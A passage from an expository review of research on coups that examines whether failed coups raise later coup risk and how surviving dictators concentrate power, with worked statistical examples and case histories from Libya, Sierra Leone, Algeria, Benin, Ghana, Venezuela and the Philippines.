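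Dynamic models try to get around this problem by jointly estimating how prone each country is, judging from its whole record, and how much a recent attempt adds to its risk. Among countries with two attempts in ten years, every pair of years is equally likely if each country's risk never changes. Nine of the 45 possible pairs are consecutive years, so the attempts should fall in consecutive years in 20 percent of these countries. If this happened in 40 percent of them, fixed proneness could not explain the difference. Researchers also have to allow for what happened before their data begin, since a country that enters a dataset in 1950 may already have had several coups.

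A fixed proneness to coup attempts can't explain the most extreme clusters. A country with a constant yearly risk of 20 percent would have five attempts in a single year less than once every 100,000 years, yet Togo had five in 1991.

But such clusters don't prove an aftereffect either, because a temporary crisis could cause several attempts. Suppose a country has a 3 percent risk of an attempt in a normal year and a 30 percent risk in a crisis year. One year in ten is a crisis year, and each crisis year has a two-thirds chance of being followed by another. The country's risk is then about 13 percent in the year after an attempt and 5 percent after a quiet year, even though attempts have no effect on later risk. Fixed effects can't remove this difference, because it arises within one country. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge this possibility and added many other variables to try to rule it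 out, but some crises are hard to measure.

Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, describes a crisis of this sort. He used statistical models to predict when presidents would be overthrown, then studied the cases the models got wrong. Where they predicted an overthrow that did not happen, he often found an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expected an unpopular president to fall soon. That expectation could encourage one group of officers to attempt a coup in March and, if it failed, another group to try in June. The second attempt would result from the president's weakness and might have happened without the first.

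Gassebner and colleagues found that the chance of a coup attempt in a given month was about 0.4 percentage points higher in years with purges. The association remained when they compared each country with itself over time. This finding fits the theory that officers attempt coups because they fear being purged. But the data on purges are yearly, so a purge in June that punished a coup attempt in March would produce the same pattern.

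### What follows a failed coup

Estimates that pool failed and successful coups are a poor guide to what happens after a failed one, partly because a successful coup usually brings in a new government. In Little's model, new regimes are prone to coups for several reasons. Failed and successful coups also seem to have somewhat different causes. Collier and Hoeffler found that higher military spending in Africa reduced the risk of a successful coup but had a weaker effect on plots and attempts.

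Koga includes the two kinds of event separately in her model. She estimates how likely a dictator who has defeated a coup is to face another failed attempt, compared with a similar dictator who has never faced one. For these estimates, she assumes that the first dictator defeated the earlier coup in his second year in power.

| Years since the failed coup | Yearly risk of another failed coup | Yearly risk for a dictator with no earlier failed coup |
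|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The gap is statistically significant for the first five years. After that, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect continues. Part of the decline is unrelated to the failed coup, since the risk falls for both groups as dictators stay in power longer. The ratio between the two risks drops from about 2.5 to 1.4 over the ten years, but that estimated drop is so uncertain that the ratio may not change at all.

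It is less clear whether a failed coup leads to more attempts overall. Dictators who had defeated a coup attempt had about 1.5 times the odds of facing another, failed or successful, as dictators who had not (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 3.4). Koga concludes that an earlier failure does not affect whether anyone attempts a coup, but the wide interval is also consistent with a large increase.

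Suppose that a dictator normally has a 2 percent yearly chance of facing a failed coup and a 2 percent chance of falling to a successful one. If Koga's main estimates are right, defeating a coup would raise the first chance to about 5 percent and lower the second to about 1 percent. The yearly chance of any attempt would rise from 4 to about 6 percent, but only about one in six attempts would succeed, instead of one in two.

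Collier and Hoeffler's African data provide some support for this. They compared the 61 coups that succeeded with the 83 attempts that failed, and they mention only low income as a significant difference in the text. But their table also shows a significant difference in timing. Attempts were more likely to succeed if more time had passed since the last event, as Koga would expect. Those earlier events include successes and plots as well as failures, though, so this is only indirect evidence about failed coups.

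Koga's numbers could also arise because some dictators are always more prone to failed coups than others. Suppose that 80 percent of dictators have a fixed 1 percent yearly risk of a failed coup and the other 20 percent have a fixed 7 percent risk. Dictators who have just faced a failed coup would have a 4.8 percent risk of another in the following year, compared with 2.1 percent for the rest. These figures are close to her first-year estimates, even though in this example a failed coup does not change the risk of another. Koga's control variables may not capture all such differences between dictators, and she does not restrict her comparisons to the same country over time.

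Her results for successful coups seem to contradict the coup trap, Londregan and Poole's finding that a coup makes later overthrows more likely. At the start of their rule, dictators who had taken power in a coup had about 0.3 times the odds of being overthrown in one, compared with other new dictators. This advantage was no longer significant after the first few years.

Both results could be right, since they rely on different comparisons. Koga compares dictators with one another and controls for whether the country has political parties. Dictators in countries with parties had about one-ninth the odds of being overthrown. If coup leaders tend to ban parties, a coup could make a country less stable, but controlling for parties excludes that effect. A country that has just had a coup might then be in more danger than before, even though its new ruler is safer than other new rulers without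 parties.

It therefore remains unclear how a failed coup itself affects the risk of further attempts. Koga separates failures from successes but can't rule out that some countries were already more prone to coups. Gassebner and colleagues account for lasting differences between countries but group failures and successes together. A better study would separate failures from successes and account for both lasting differences between countries and temporary crises.

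Forecasters already estimate the risks of successful and failed coups separately. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward gave Turkey, which had defeated a coup attempt in July 2016, a 4 percent chance of a successful coup and a 6 percent chance of a failed one. Researchers could also separate earlier attempts by outcome, and ask how each risk changes after a failure and after a success.

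### Whether open political competition ends the cycle

Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán conclude that a country can escape the coup trap by establishing open political competition. In countries without it, a president's risk of being overthrown was highest early on and fell with time in office. In competitive systems, the risk was much lower on average and stayed about the same over time. Income, inequality, economic growth and the president's legislative powers made no difference to the risk of coups.

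The decline in coup risk in noncompetitive systems may be partly due to sorting, since the weakest presidents fall first. Sorting does not as easily explain the lower average risk in competitive systems. But competition may be a result of escaping the coup trap as well as a cause. Elections are easier to establish once the army has lost the will or ability to overturn them, and coups would have become rarer in those countries even without elections.

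Lehoucq's book suggests that competition is not the only way to end chronic instability. It covers more than 320 coups in the same 18 countries between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which removed the president. About half a dozen countries escaped chronic instability. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and then negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built dictatorships that lasted for decades. The book's statistical model correctly predicts 80 percent of successful coups, but accurate prediction does not necessarily show what would prevent them.

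Collier and Hoeffler's global results fit the idea that countries can escape repeated coup attempts by becoming either fully democratic or fully autocratic. Partly democratic regimes had about twice the risk of a successful coup as full democracies or full autocracies. This may be why Gassebner and colleagues found no robust link between democracy and coup attempts. They divided countries into democracies and non-democracies, so the most vulnerable regimes could have been in both groups.

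Term limits may be one of the more useful features of political competition. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that a country with average characteristics has a 0.62 percent yearly risk of a successful coup with presidential term limits and a 1.57 percent risk without them. The risk also rose the longer a head of government stayed in office. Plotters may be more willing to wait if they know the president will leave soon. But perhaps only presidents who already feel secure accept term limits, in which case the limits reduce the risk by less than the difference between these estimates.

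Even if established competition protects a country, the transition to it can be dangerous. Cho (2015), in *The Armed Forces and the Fate of Emerging Democracies*, finds that democratization makes coups more likely in the short run. Cho cites Kristen Harkness's research on 40 African transitions to democracy since the end of the Cold War, 20 of which were followed by military coups within four years. If the risk was constant, it was about 16 percent a year. Many of these countries were probably coup-prone before their transitions, so democratization probably did not cause all of those coups.

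Some new democracies fail several times before one survives. The South Korean army ended attempts at democracy in 1961 and 1980, but it did not intervene after the transition of 1987. Cho thinks much depends on how the previous dictator organized and controlled his army. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak kept his officers loyal with money and privileges, and by some estimates the military came to control up to 40 percent of the economy. The military abandoned him during the mass protests of 2011 and overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, two years later. A ruler's measures to protect himself from coups can therefore leave the next government with an army that has the means and a strong motive to remove it.

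## Before-and-after studies of how survivors concentrate power

Dictators who defeat a coup attempt tend to take much more personal control of their governments within a year or two. Researchers can establish this more firmly than any effect on tenure or later attempts, because they can score a dictator's control every year he is in power and compare the scores from before and after the attempt. It is harder to tell whether the extra control keeps him in office, since some measures that weaken plotters also provoke them or create new enemies.

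### Measuring personal control

The main evidence comes from *The Rush to Personalize*, which covers dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. It measures personalism each year on a scale from 0 (no personal control) to 1 (the most), using a statistical model that combines eight indicators.

Four of these concern the security forces. They record whether the dictator personally controls the security apparatus, has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and has arrested or killed officers without trial. The other four concern civilian institutions. They record whether he alone controls appointments to high office, whether he has created a party to support him, whether he picks the party's executive committee, and whether that committee is absent or merely approves his decisions.

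In Iraq the score rose unusually fast. On 30 June 1973, Nadhim Kazzar of the public security department led a coup attempt against President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein. Afterwards, a constitutional amendment gave the president more power, and al-Bakr took over the defense ministry. The regime also set up a new intelligence agency, with Saddam's half-brother as its deputy head. Iraq's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 within a year. The score for Vladimir Putin, who faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, rose from 0.54 to 0.61 over the whole decade.

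### How much control rises after a failed coup

On average, a dictator's score rises by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year in which he survives one. The extra 0.05 is roughly what a dictator gains in six years without an attempt.

The predicted score, traced month by month, fell from 0.385 three years before the failed coup to 0.36 one year before, and was 0.366 when the coup took place. It rose to 0.497 two years after the coup and leveled off in the third year. This fits the theory that a failed coup frees a dictator from his allies' threats only briefly, so he would have to grab power quickly.

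The next table shows regression estimates that compare each leader with himself, using the two main lists of coups. The numbers in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome and period | Colpus | Powell and Thyne |
|---|---|---|
| Personalism, three years before and after | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12) |
| Personalism, all years and all dictators | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) |
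| Security forces only, three years before and after | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) |
| Party and civilian posts only, three years before and after | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

The change in the first row looks small next to the rise from 0.366 to 0.497, mainly because the row compares three-year averages. If the score rises steadily for two years and then stays level, it averages about 0.45 over the three years, or 0.08 above the earlier average.

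These short-run regressions don't control for the usual upward drift in personalism. The midpoints of the two periods are three years apart, so ordinary drift of 0.009 a year could account for 0.027 of the increase, more than a third of it. But the survivors' scores were falling slightly before the coup attempts, so they don't seem to have been following the usual trend. The increase also appeared both among dictators who already had a lot of personal control and among those with little.

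Over a dictator's whole time in office, the estimated effect is smaller and at best marginally significant. Other dictators may slowly catch up, in which case a failed coup mostly speeds up a concentration of power that would have happened anyway. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish this possibility from a modest permanent increase.

### Which kinds of control increase

The researchers expected the increase to be largest in the security forces, since soldiers or police take part in nearly all coups, and they concluded that it was. The estimates for the security forces are larger than those for civilian institutions, and only the security-force estimates are statistically significant. However, the difference between the two may be due to chance. It is about 0.09 with the Colpus data, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12 if the two estimates are independent, and only 0.04 with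 Powell and Thyne's data.

The appendix gives separate results for each indicator, shown here as changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Indicator | Colpus | Powell and Thyne |
|---|---|---|
| Purges of officers | +16* | +8* |
| Promotion of officers for loyalty | +12* | +8* |
| Loyal paramilitary force | +7 | +4 |
| Personal control of the security apparatus | +9 | +10 |
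| Personal control of high appointments | +10* | +12* |
| New support party | +7 | +7 |
| Choice of the party's executive committee | −3 | 0 |
| Powerless or absent executive committee | +2 | +6 |

The result for loyalty-based promotion is similar to those for purges and high appointments once the indicators are put on the same scale. The appendix describes it as the strongest result, but its indicator runs from 0 to 2 while the others run from 0 to 1, so its values are halved in the table. In Powell and Thyne's data, the largest increase is in control of high appointments, one of the civilian indicators. Survivors seem to concentrate on who gets the important jobs in the army and in government, and to leave the party's internal workings largely unchanged.

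The purge indicator could make the finding circular, because a dictator who shoots the plotters without trial gets a higher personalism score even if he changes nothing else. A security score rebuilt without purges still rose by 0.08 with the Colpus data and by 0.07 with Powell and Thyne's data.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in comparable countries from the change in countries with a failed coup. For example, if the number of rival security forces grew by 0.5 after failed coups and by 0.2 in comparable countries, the estimated effect would be 0.3. The paper's own estimate of the effect on counterbalancing, or splitting the security forces, was statistically significant but moderate, which is consistent with the small increases in the table for new paramilitary forces.

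### Whether the power grab came first

A dictator who is already taking power from his allies may provoke them into a coup. His score would then be higher after the coup than before it, even if the coup's failure had no effect.

The researchers tested whether personalism was higher before failed coups as well as after them. A failed coup was associated with a personalism score about 0.07 higher one year later. The score one year before a failed coup was about 0.02 higher, which was not statistically significant, and the results for two and three years before were not significant either.

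This makes it unlikely that most of the increase came years before the coup, but the data don't show what happened in the months just before it. The personalism score describes each country on 1 January, so a power grab in November and the effects of a coup attempt in December would both first appear in the next year's score. In Algeria, for instance, President Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council four days before his rivals attempted a coup in December 1967.

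### How synthetic control works

**Synthetic control** estimates what would have happened to a dictator without the coup attempt, which a before-and-after comparison can't show. It compares him with an average of several other dictators, weighted to resemble him before the attempt.

Suppose that a dictator's score was 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 in the three years before a failed coup. No other dictator matches him, but dictator A scored 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, and dictator B scored 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44. Giving each of them a weight of one half reproduces his scores exactly. A year after the coup, he scores 0.42, while A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.45. The estimate is:

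Without the coup: (0.5 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.45) = 0.35

Effect of the coup: 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07

A computer searches for the weights that give the closest match before the event. The method is convincing only if that match is good, because otherwise the two lines would probably have diverged even without the event.

The researchers applied this to 23 leader spells with a failed coup and no successful coup within three years on either side. They aligned the cases by the month of the coup, since the coups happened decades apart. The comparison group was 39 leader spells with at least one successful coup and no failed one, each given an invented coup date. The two groups had similar scores before the date. Twelve months afterwards, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher.

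The same method showed sharp increases in six individual countries: Algeria, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Benin, Iraq and Sierra Leone. These are useful illustrations, but they are selected cases, so they don't show how many other countries had no increase.

### Problems with the comparison group

The comparison group is leaders who were overthrown in coups, chosen because luck often decides whether a coup succeeds. If so, these leaders were about as likely to face a coup as the survivors were, which should make them a fairer comparison than dictators in stable countries.

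But a leader no longer has a personalism score once a coup removes him, so his scores after the invented date must come from before his real coup. The study therefore compares dictators who had just defeated a coup with dictators who were still in office and would later lose power to one. Luck on the day of the coup doesn't make those two groups alike.

Comparing survivors with dictators whom coups removed could exaggerate the effect. If personal control prevents coups, they are less likely to remove dictators who gained a lot of it, so the comparison leaders would have gained less than usual. But this bias is probably small. Dictators in general gain only 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, so even if the comparison leaders gained nothing, using ordinary dictators instead would lower the estimate only from 0.06 to about 0.05.

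The choice of survivors is a bigger limitation. The sample excludes anyone who fell to a coup within three years, so it omits dictators whose power grabs provoked a successful coup, as well as those who fell before they could attempt a power grab. The 0.06 therefore describes survivors who went on to last a while, and doesn't measure how risky it was for them to take more power.

### Assassination attempts and civil wars

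A failed coup might increase a dictator's control only because any violent attack gives him an excuse to take more power. If so, his control should also increase after a failed assassination attempt or the start of a civil war. The researchers used both as placebo tests, which look for an effect where their theory predicts none.

They expected assassination attempts to matter less because a handful of people can carry one out, often from outside the regime. A failed attempt may reveal little about which generals are disloyal, and the dictator often survives by luck. It also threatens his colleagues less than a coup would, so they have less reason to accept a power grab in exchange for protection.

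Personalism dipped slightly after civil wars began and then recovered. After failed assassination attempts, it fell sharply before slowly rising again.

This counts against the idea that a dictator needs only a pretext to concentrate power. The sharp fall is puzzling, though, because the theory predicts little change, and surviving an assassination attempt should not make a dictator give up power. The fall may come from a small or unusual set of cases. If so, the lack of an increase is weaker evidence too.

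### Which ministers lose their jobs

*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016 and measured the share of the cabinet that changed each year. An extra 8 to 11 percent of ministers lost their posts in the year after a failed coup, according to the researchers' summary on The Journal of Politics Blog.

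Defense ministers, foreign ministers, vice presidents and deputy prime ministers were at particular risk of removal. The risk was greatest for those who were new or did not belong to the dictator's party. Loyal veterans with minor ministries were no more likely to lose their posts than in any other year. Dictators therefore seem to remove people who could help organize a coup, even if those people had no part in the last one.

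Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the original code, got identical results, and then varied the methods. A failed coup raised cabinet turnover by about 12 percentage points when they compared each country with itself over time, and by about 7 points when they compared each leader with himself over time. In a cabinet of 25, that is about three extra departures by the first estimate and slightly fewer than two by the second.

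The lower figure, 7 points, is a better guide to what a surviving leader does, because comparisons within a country can also pick up the turnover that follows a change of leader. Nonviolent protest campaigns, for example, raised turnover by about 9 points in the country comparison but not at all in the leader comparison, probably because some campaigns brought in a new leader with his own ministers. Even 7 points is substantial, about the same as the effect of an election in these countries.

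The finding held in most of the checks, but two weakened it. The effect was no longer significant when Oswald and colleagues added measures of coup-proofing to the model with the most controls. They also found no significant effect within a leader's time in office when they replaced actual coup attempts with each country's estimated risk of one. Perhaps leaders react more to an attack than to danger in general, although estimated risk is also a much rougher measure than an observed coup attempt.

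The differences between ministers of different ranks depended more on the method. Risk increased less for medium-ranking ministers than for the comparison rank, by 29 percentage points in one model and 16 in another better suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

Cabinets don't always include the most powerful people. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) notes that many Soviet ministers were technocrats, while the party leadership held real power. The paper studies 16 ruling institutions between 1922 and 2020, including party committees and military boards, and finds that dictators were more likely to purge colleagues who had entered the leadership when the regime began. These founders had their own followers and knew one another well.

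Some veteran ministers may therefore be safer than others. Long service may reassure a dictator if he appointed the minister himself, but worry him if the minister helped put him in power.

### Repression of the wider population

Curtice and Arnon (2020), in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, studied physical integrity rights, which protect people from state abuses such as torture, political imprisonment and killing. Between 1980 and 2015, governments respected these rights less after both successful and failed coups, and the abuses lasted longer after failed ones.

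The slight drop in repression in the data for 1950 to 2010 doesn't contradict this, because it wasn't statistically significant and the analysis left out the year of the coup.

Curtice and Arnon attribute the longer reprisals to a lack of information about whom to punish. The theory behind the personalism study assumes almost the opposite, that a failed coup exposes a leader's enemies. Both could be partly right, because a failed coup exposes the officers who seized the radio station but not those who promised to join and then stayed home. A leader can quickly replace the known plotters and spend years hunting for the rest. If so, evidence that a leader gained control soon after the coup doesn't show that he felt secure.

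### Whether rival security forces protect a leader

More control would make a leader safer from coups if it reduced the number of attempts or their chance of success. The best evidence on these two effects concerns counterbalancing.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces around the world with 16 case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarized police or other armed units stood outside the army's command, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may lose their pay and status if the president falls, so they are more willing to fight for him than ordinary soldiers. The difficulty of coordinating plotters across several forces mattered less.

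Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Regular officers may resent losing money and influence to the new force, and they have a reason to act before it is fully trained.

In a hypothetical example, a leader has a 6 percent yearly chance of facing a coup attempt, and half of all attempts succeed. He creates a new guard, which cuts the success rate to 30 percent but provokes more attempts in the first year:

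Before: 0.06 × 0.50 = 3 percent

First year: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent

Later years: 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8 percent

The guard protects the leader only after the first year, if he survives that long. This is a good reason to create it just after defeating a coup, when officers may be less able to retaliate.

The link between new forces and coup attempts may not be entirely causal. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a Strategy Bridge review of De Bruin's later book, notes her caution that the danger of a coup may lead rulers to counterbalance. A leader who hears rumors of a plot might create a guard in March and then face a coup attempt in June that would have happened anyway. This would make new forces appear to provoke more attempts than they do.

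The evidence on coup success rates could be biased in either direction. If threatened leaders are the most likely to build rival forces, the evidence understates how well those forces prevent successful coups. But Sudduth found that leaders did less coup-proofing as their coup risk rose. If secure leaders build most of the rival forces, some of the apparent protection comes from the leaders' existing strength.

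### How coup-proofing can shift the danger elsewhere

De Bruin, whose book covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, argues that counterbalancing makes a coup more likely to turn into a war, because the soldiers who stage it and those who resist it both have the means and the motive to keep fighting. She contrasts the bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with the 1965 coup there, which escalated into a civil war.

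A coup attempt that becomes a civil war may count as a failure in the data because the plotters did not take power within days. The leader may still lose the war, or win it with the country devastated.

Personal control also does little to stop a small group that wants only to kill the leader. Bangladesh was one of the six countries where personalism rose sharply after a failed coup, yet army officers killed its president, Ziaur Rahman, in 1981. In Iraq, the new concentration of power eventually helped President al-Bakr's deputy, Saddam Hussein, who pushed him aside in 1979.

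Coup-proofing can also weaken the regime's army. Officers chosen for loyalty may be less competent, and units set up to watch one another have trouble fighting together. Powell argues in *Coups and Conflict* (2012) that leaders weigh several threats at once and choose the strategy most likely to keep them in power. A leader who has just survived a coup attempt has good reason to guard against his own officers more than against rebels, even if doing so makes a later rebellion harder to defeat.

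The political scientist Philip Roessler makes a related argument about ethnic exclusion in Africa. Rulers who fear a coup by members of a rival ethnic group may force that group out of the government and army. This makes a coup harder because the group no longer has officers near the center of power, but it also gives the group a reason to rebel, which raises the risk of civil war.

That trade can help the leader while endangering the regime. Suppose that exclusion cuts his yearly risk of falling to a coup from 4 to 1 percent, but raises his risk of falling to rebels from 1 to 3 percent. His total risk falls from 5 to 4 percent. In the *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* data, about half of successful coups ended the regime as well as the leader's rule. If rebels who win always end it, the regime's yearly risk is:

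Before: (0.5 × 4) + 1 = 3 percent

After: (0.5 × 1) + 3 = 3.5 percent

A study that counted only coups would make the leader look four times as safe, even though his total risk had fallen by a fifth and his regime had become more likely to collapse.

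## Case histories of leaders who survived an attempt

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya defeated coup attempts in 1975, 1980 and 1993 before rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011. Yearly data record the three failed attempts and his long time in office, but not who plotted each attempt, what he did to the plotters, or who was left to try again. Case histories help fill those gaps. The leaders here illustrate different mechanisms and are not a representative sample, so their histories can't show how often each outcome occurs.

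### Long rule after a failed coup

Gaddafi seized power in 1969 with a group of young officers and ruled through a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. For a while he seemed to be losing influence, handing the post of prime minister to a colleague in 1972 and giving up his remaining administrative duties in 1974. In 1975, a faction of the council and several army officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He also stopped selecting officers on professional grounds and began giving sensitive posts to members of his tribe, and later his family.

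In August 1980 an air force unit at Tobruk rebelled, and Gaddafi needed help from East German advisers to defeat it. He then armed his "revolutionary committees" and created several overlapping paramilitary forces, including a brigade under one of his sons. Members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been loyal to him, took part in another attempt in 1993. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classes the Warfalla as junior partners in the regime because they held no key positions in the air force or internal security. After the 1993 attempt, Gaddafi relied entirely on his own guard for protection.

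The plotters against Gaddafi came from a different part of the regime each time. His purges may have stopped the same people from trying again, but they did not stop others.

When a popular uprising began in eastern Libya in February 2011, many regular soldiers there changed sides or went home. Gaddafi's best-equipped brigades kept fighting, but NATO aircraft bombed them. The rebels took the capital in August and killed Gaddafi in October, ending his regime. His neglect of the regular army had probably made a coup less likely, but it also left him with fewer dependable troops to fight the uprising.

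Siaka Stevens, the prime minister of Sierra Leone, came closer to being overthrown. Brigadier John Bangura had led the coup that allowed Stevens to take office in 1968, and Stevens later made him head of the army. But Bangura grew uneasy as Stevens purged officers from Bangura's ethnic group, the Temne, and banned a party led by one of Bangura's associates. On 23 March 1971 a major attacked Stevens's residence, and Bangura took over the coup and announced it on the radio while Stevens hid. Some soldiers from other ethnic groups refused to follow Bangura. Then the army's third-in-command, Sam King, denounced the coup in a broadcast, and other senior officers arrested Bangura. This fits Singh's view of coups as coordination games, since King's broadcast gave officers reason to expect that Bangura would lose.

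Stevens made most of his changes within a month:

- On 26 March he signed a defense pact with Guinea, and the first of 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers arrived two days later to protect him.
- He paid his remaining loyal soldiers about 40,000 leones to accept the Guineans and their own disarmament.
- On 4 April he proposed a new paramilitary force, on the grounds that the country could not afford a large army.
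- In mid-April he had parliament pass a new constitution, and he then amended it to make himself an executive president.

Stevens's government executed Bangura in June. Stevens gave command of the army to Joseph Momoh, a 34-year-old from his own ethnic group who had passed him intelligence during the attempt.

No later attempt came close to removing Stevens. In 1975 his government hanged eight people, including the former finance minister Mohamed Forna, over an alleged plot. Forna's daughter, the writer Aminatta Forna, has argued that the state fabricated the case, so the executions may be better evidence of how Stevens treated his opponents than of the danger he was in.

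Stevens stayed in office for 14 years after the failed coup, then retired by choice in 1985 and picked Momoh as his successor. On 30 April 1992, junior officers who had been fighting rebels in the east of the country came to the capital, angry about their pay and conditions. Momoh fled, and the coup ended the regime Stevens had built.

In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène's rival Colonel Tahar Zbiri had gained control of much of the army. In December 1967, days after Boumédiène began removing Zbiri's allies, Zbiri sent several tank battalions toward Algiers, but gendarmes and air force units stopped them. Zbiri went into hiding, organized several attempts to assassinate Boumédiène, and fled to Tunisia the following June. Boumédiène abolished the general staff, which left the officers with no leadership outside the defense ministry, which he controlled. The ruling council shrank from 26 members to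 14 by 1970, and to eight by the time Boumédiène fell terminally ill in 1978. He died that December, and the regime survived under another officer, Chadli Bendjedid.

Mathieu Kérékou of Benin used a weak coup attempt to get rid of a more dangerous rival. In January 1975, Captain Janvier Assogba, a member of his junta, accused him of corruption and led part of a commando unit in a badly prepared attack. A court sentenced seven of the plotters to death. In June, soldiers shot dead the interior minister, Michel Aikpé, who was popular and had his own following among the officers. The official story was that he had been having an affair with Kérékou's wife. His death set off a general strike and student protests, and two other officers proved their loyalty by suppressing them. By the end of the year, Kérékou had created the country's only legal party. He also built up a North Korean-trained presidential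 guard with the best weapons in the country.

The guard could protect Kérékou from the army, but it couldn't help him in an economic crisis. By 1989 his government could no longer pay its employees, and in 1990 a national conference took away most of his powers. He lost the 1991 election, which ended his regime. He won the presidency back in the 1996 election and served two terms.

### Plotters who came back

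In Ghana, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings took power twenty days after his first attempt failed. On 15 May 1979 he led a small group of airmen against the military government of General Fred Akuffo, and loyal troops arrested him. At his public trial, the prosecutor described Rawlings's anger about corruption and poverty, which made him a hero to many ordinary soldiers. On 4 June some of them broke him out of prison, and he went on the radio to call for support. The government fell that day, and the new rulers executed Akuffo later in the month.

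Akuffo's government had identified and caught Rawlings, the leader of the plot, but it still lost power. Many other soldiers shared his complaints and still had their weapons, and they learned from his trial that he could lead them. Yearly data would show one failed and one successful coup in Ghana in 1979, but not that Rawlings led both or that his failure had helped to make him famous.

*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classifies the June coup as a change of leader within the existing regime. Rawlings let the elections already due that month go ahead and handed power to the winner, Hilla Limann, in September. He overthrew Limann on 31 December 1981. Rawlings then defeated several coup attempts, won two presidential elections and stepped down in 2001 at the end of his final term.

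Hugo Chávez, who led Venezuela's first coup attempt of 1992, came to power almost seven years later by winning an election. On 4 February, Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, and other middle-ranking officers rebelled against President Carlos Andrés Pérez. They resented government corruption and Pérez's austerity program, which had set off deadly riots in 1989. The rebels took control of Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city, but failed to capture Pérez, who escaped from the presidential palace and appeared on television to show that he was still in charge.

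Chávez surrendered, and the government let him go on television to tell the remaining rebels to put down their weapons. He said they had not achieved their objectives "for now" and accepted responsibility for the failure. The broadcast probably saved lives, but it also made an unknown officer famous. In November, while Chávez was in prison, a second group led by senior air force and navy officers tried to overthrow Pérez. They bombed targets in Caracas, and loyal forces defeated them within a day.

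Pérez survived both attempts but did not finish his term. In May 1993, about nine months before it was due to end, the Supreme Court found grounds to try him for misusing a secret government fund, and the Senate suspended him. It is hard to tell how much the failed coups contributed. They showed how isolated he had become, but he was already deeply unpopular before them, and the corruption case might have removed him anyway.

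The next elected president, Rafael Caldera, freed Chávez in 1994. Chávez won the presidential election of December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote and had the constitution rewritten the following year. Venezuela's old party system had survived two coup attempts, then lost power in an election to the leader of one of them.

In April 2002, military commanders detained Chávez after a day of deadly protests, and a business leader, Pedro Carmona, declared himself president and dissolved parliament and the Supreme Court. Large crowds demanded Chávez's return, and loyal officers brought him back after about two days. Under the seven-day rule, this was a failed coup. Chávez removed disloyal officers from the armed forces and remained president until he died in 2013, when his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, took over.

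### Repeated attempts against an elected president

Corazon Aquino became president of the Philippines in February 1986, after a military revolt and mass protests drove out Ferdinand Marcos. Some officers who had started the revolt expected a large share of power and did not get it. They also objected to her peace talks with communist rebels and her release of political prisoners. Historians usually list seven conspiracies against her by the end of 1989, two of which the government stopped before the plotters acted openly.

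Aquino's government responded mildly to the first attempt. In July 1986, Marcos's former running mate declared himself acting president at a Manila hotel with the support of several hundred soldiers. They gave up within two days, and the armed forces chief, Fidel Ramos, had the soldiers do 30 push-ups as punishment. Aquino dismissed her defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, that November after a plot was discovered among officers close to him.

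Later attempts were much more violent. Colonel Gregorio Honasan, one of the officers who had rebelled against Marcos, led an attack on the presidential palace and the military headquarters in August 1987. Dozens of people died, and Aquino's son was wounded. Aquino responded by raising soldiers' pay and replacing some advisers the army disliked. Troops captured Honasan in December, but he persuaded his guards to let him escape from a prison ship four months later.

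In December 1989 Honasan's group joined Marcos supporters and younger officers in the largest attempt. The rebels bombed the presidential palace, seized air bases and occupied part of Manila's business district. Fighting and negotiations lasted more than a week, and about a hundred people died. Most of the army stayed with Ramos and Aquino, and American fighter jets flew over the captured bases to stop rebel aircraft from taking off.

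The last coup attempt against Aquino was the most dangerous, which suggests that the earlier failures had not convinced officers she was strong. Officers may have learned other lessons, such as the need for more allies, or concluded that the consequences of failure were mild. The history fits the pattern of repeated failed attempts that Koga found among dictators.

Aquino finished her term in June 1992 and handed power to Ramos, her elected successor. Democracy survived, but the economic damage was considerable. Ramos's government later reached a peace agreement with the rebel officers, and Honasan won a seat in the Senate in 1995. Like Chávez, he entered politics legally after his coups failed, but he joined the existing system instead of replacing it.

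### Survivors in 2025 and 2026

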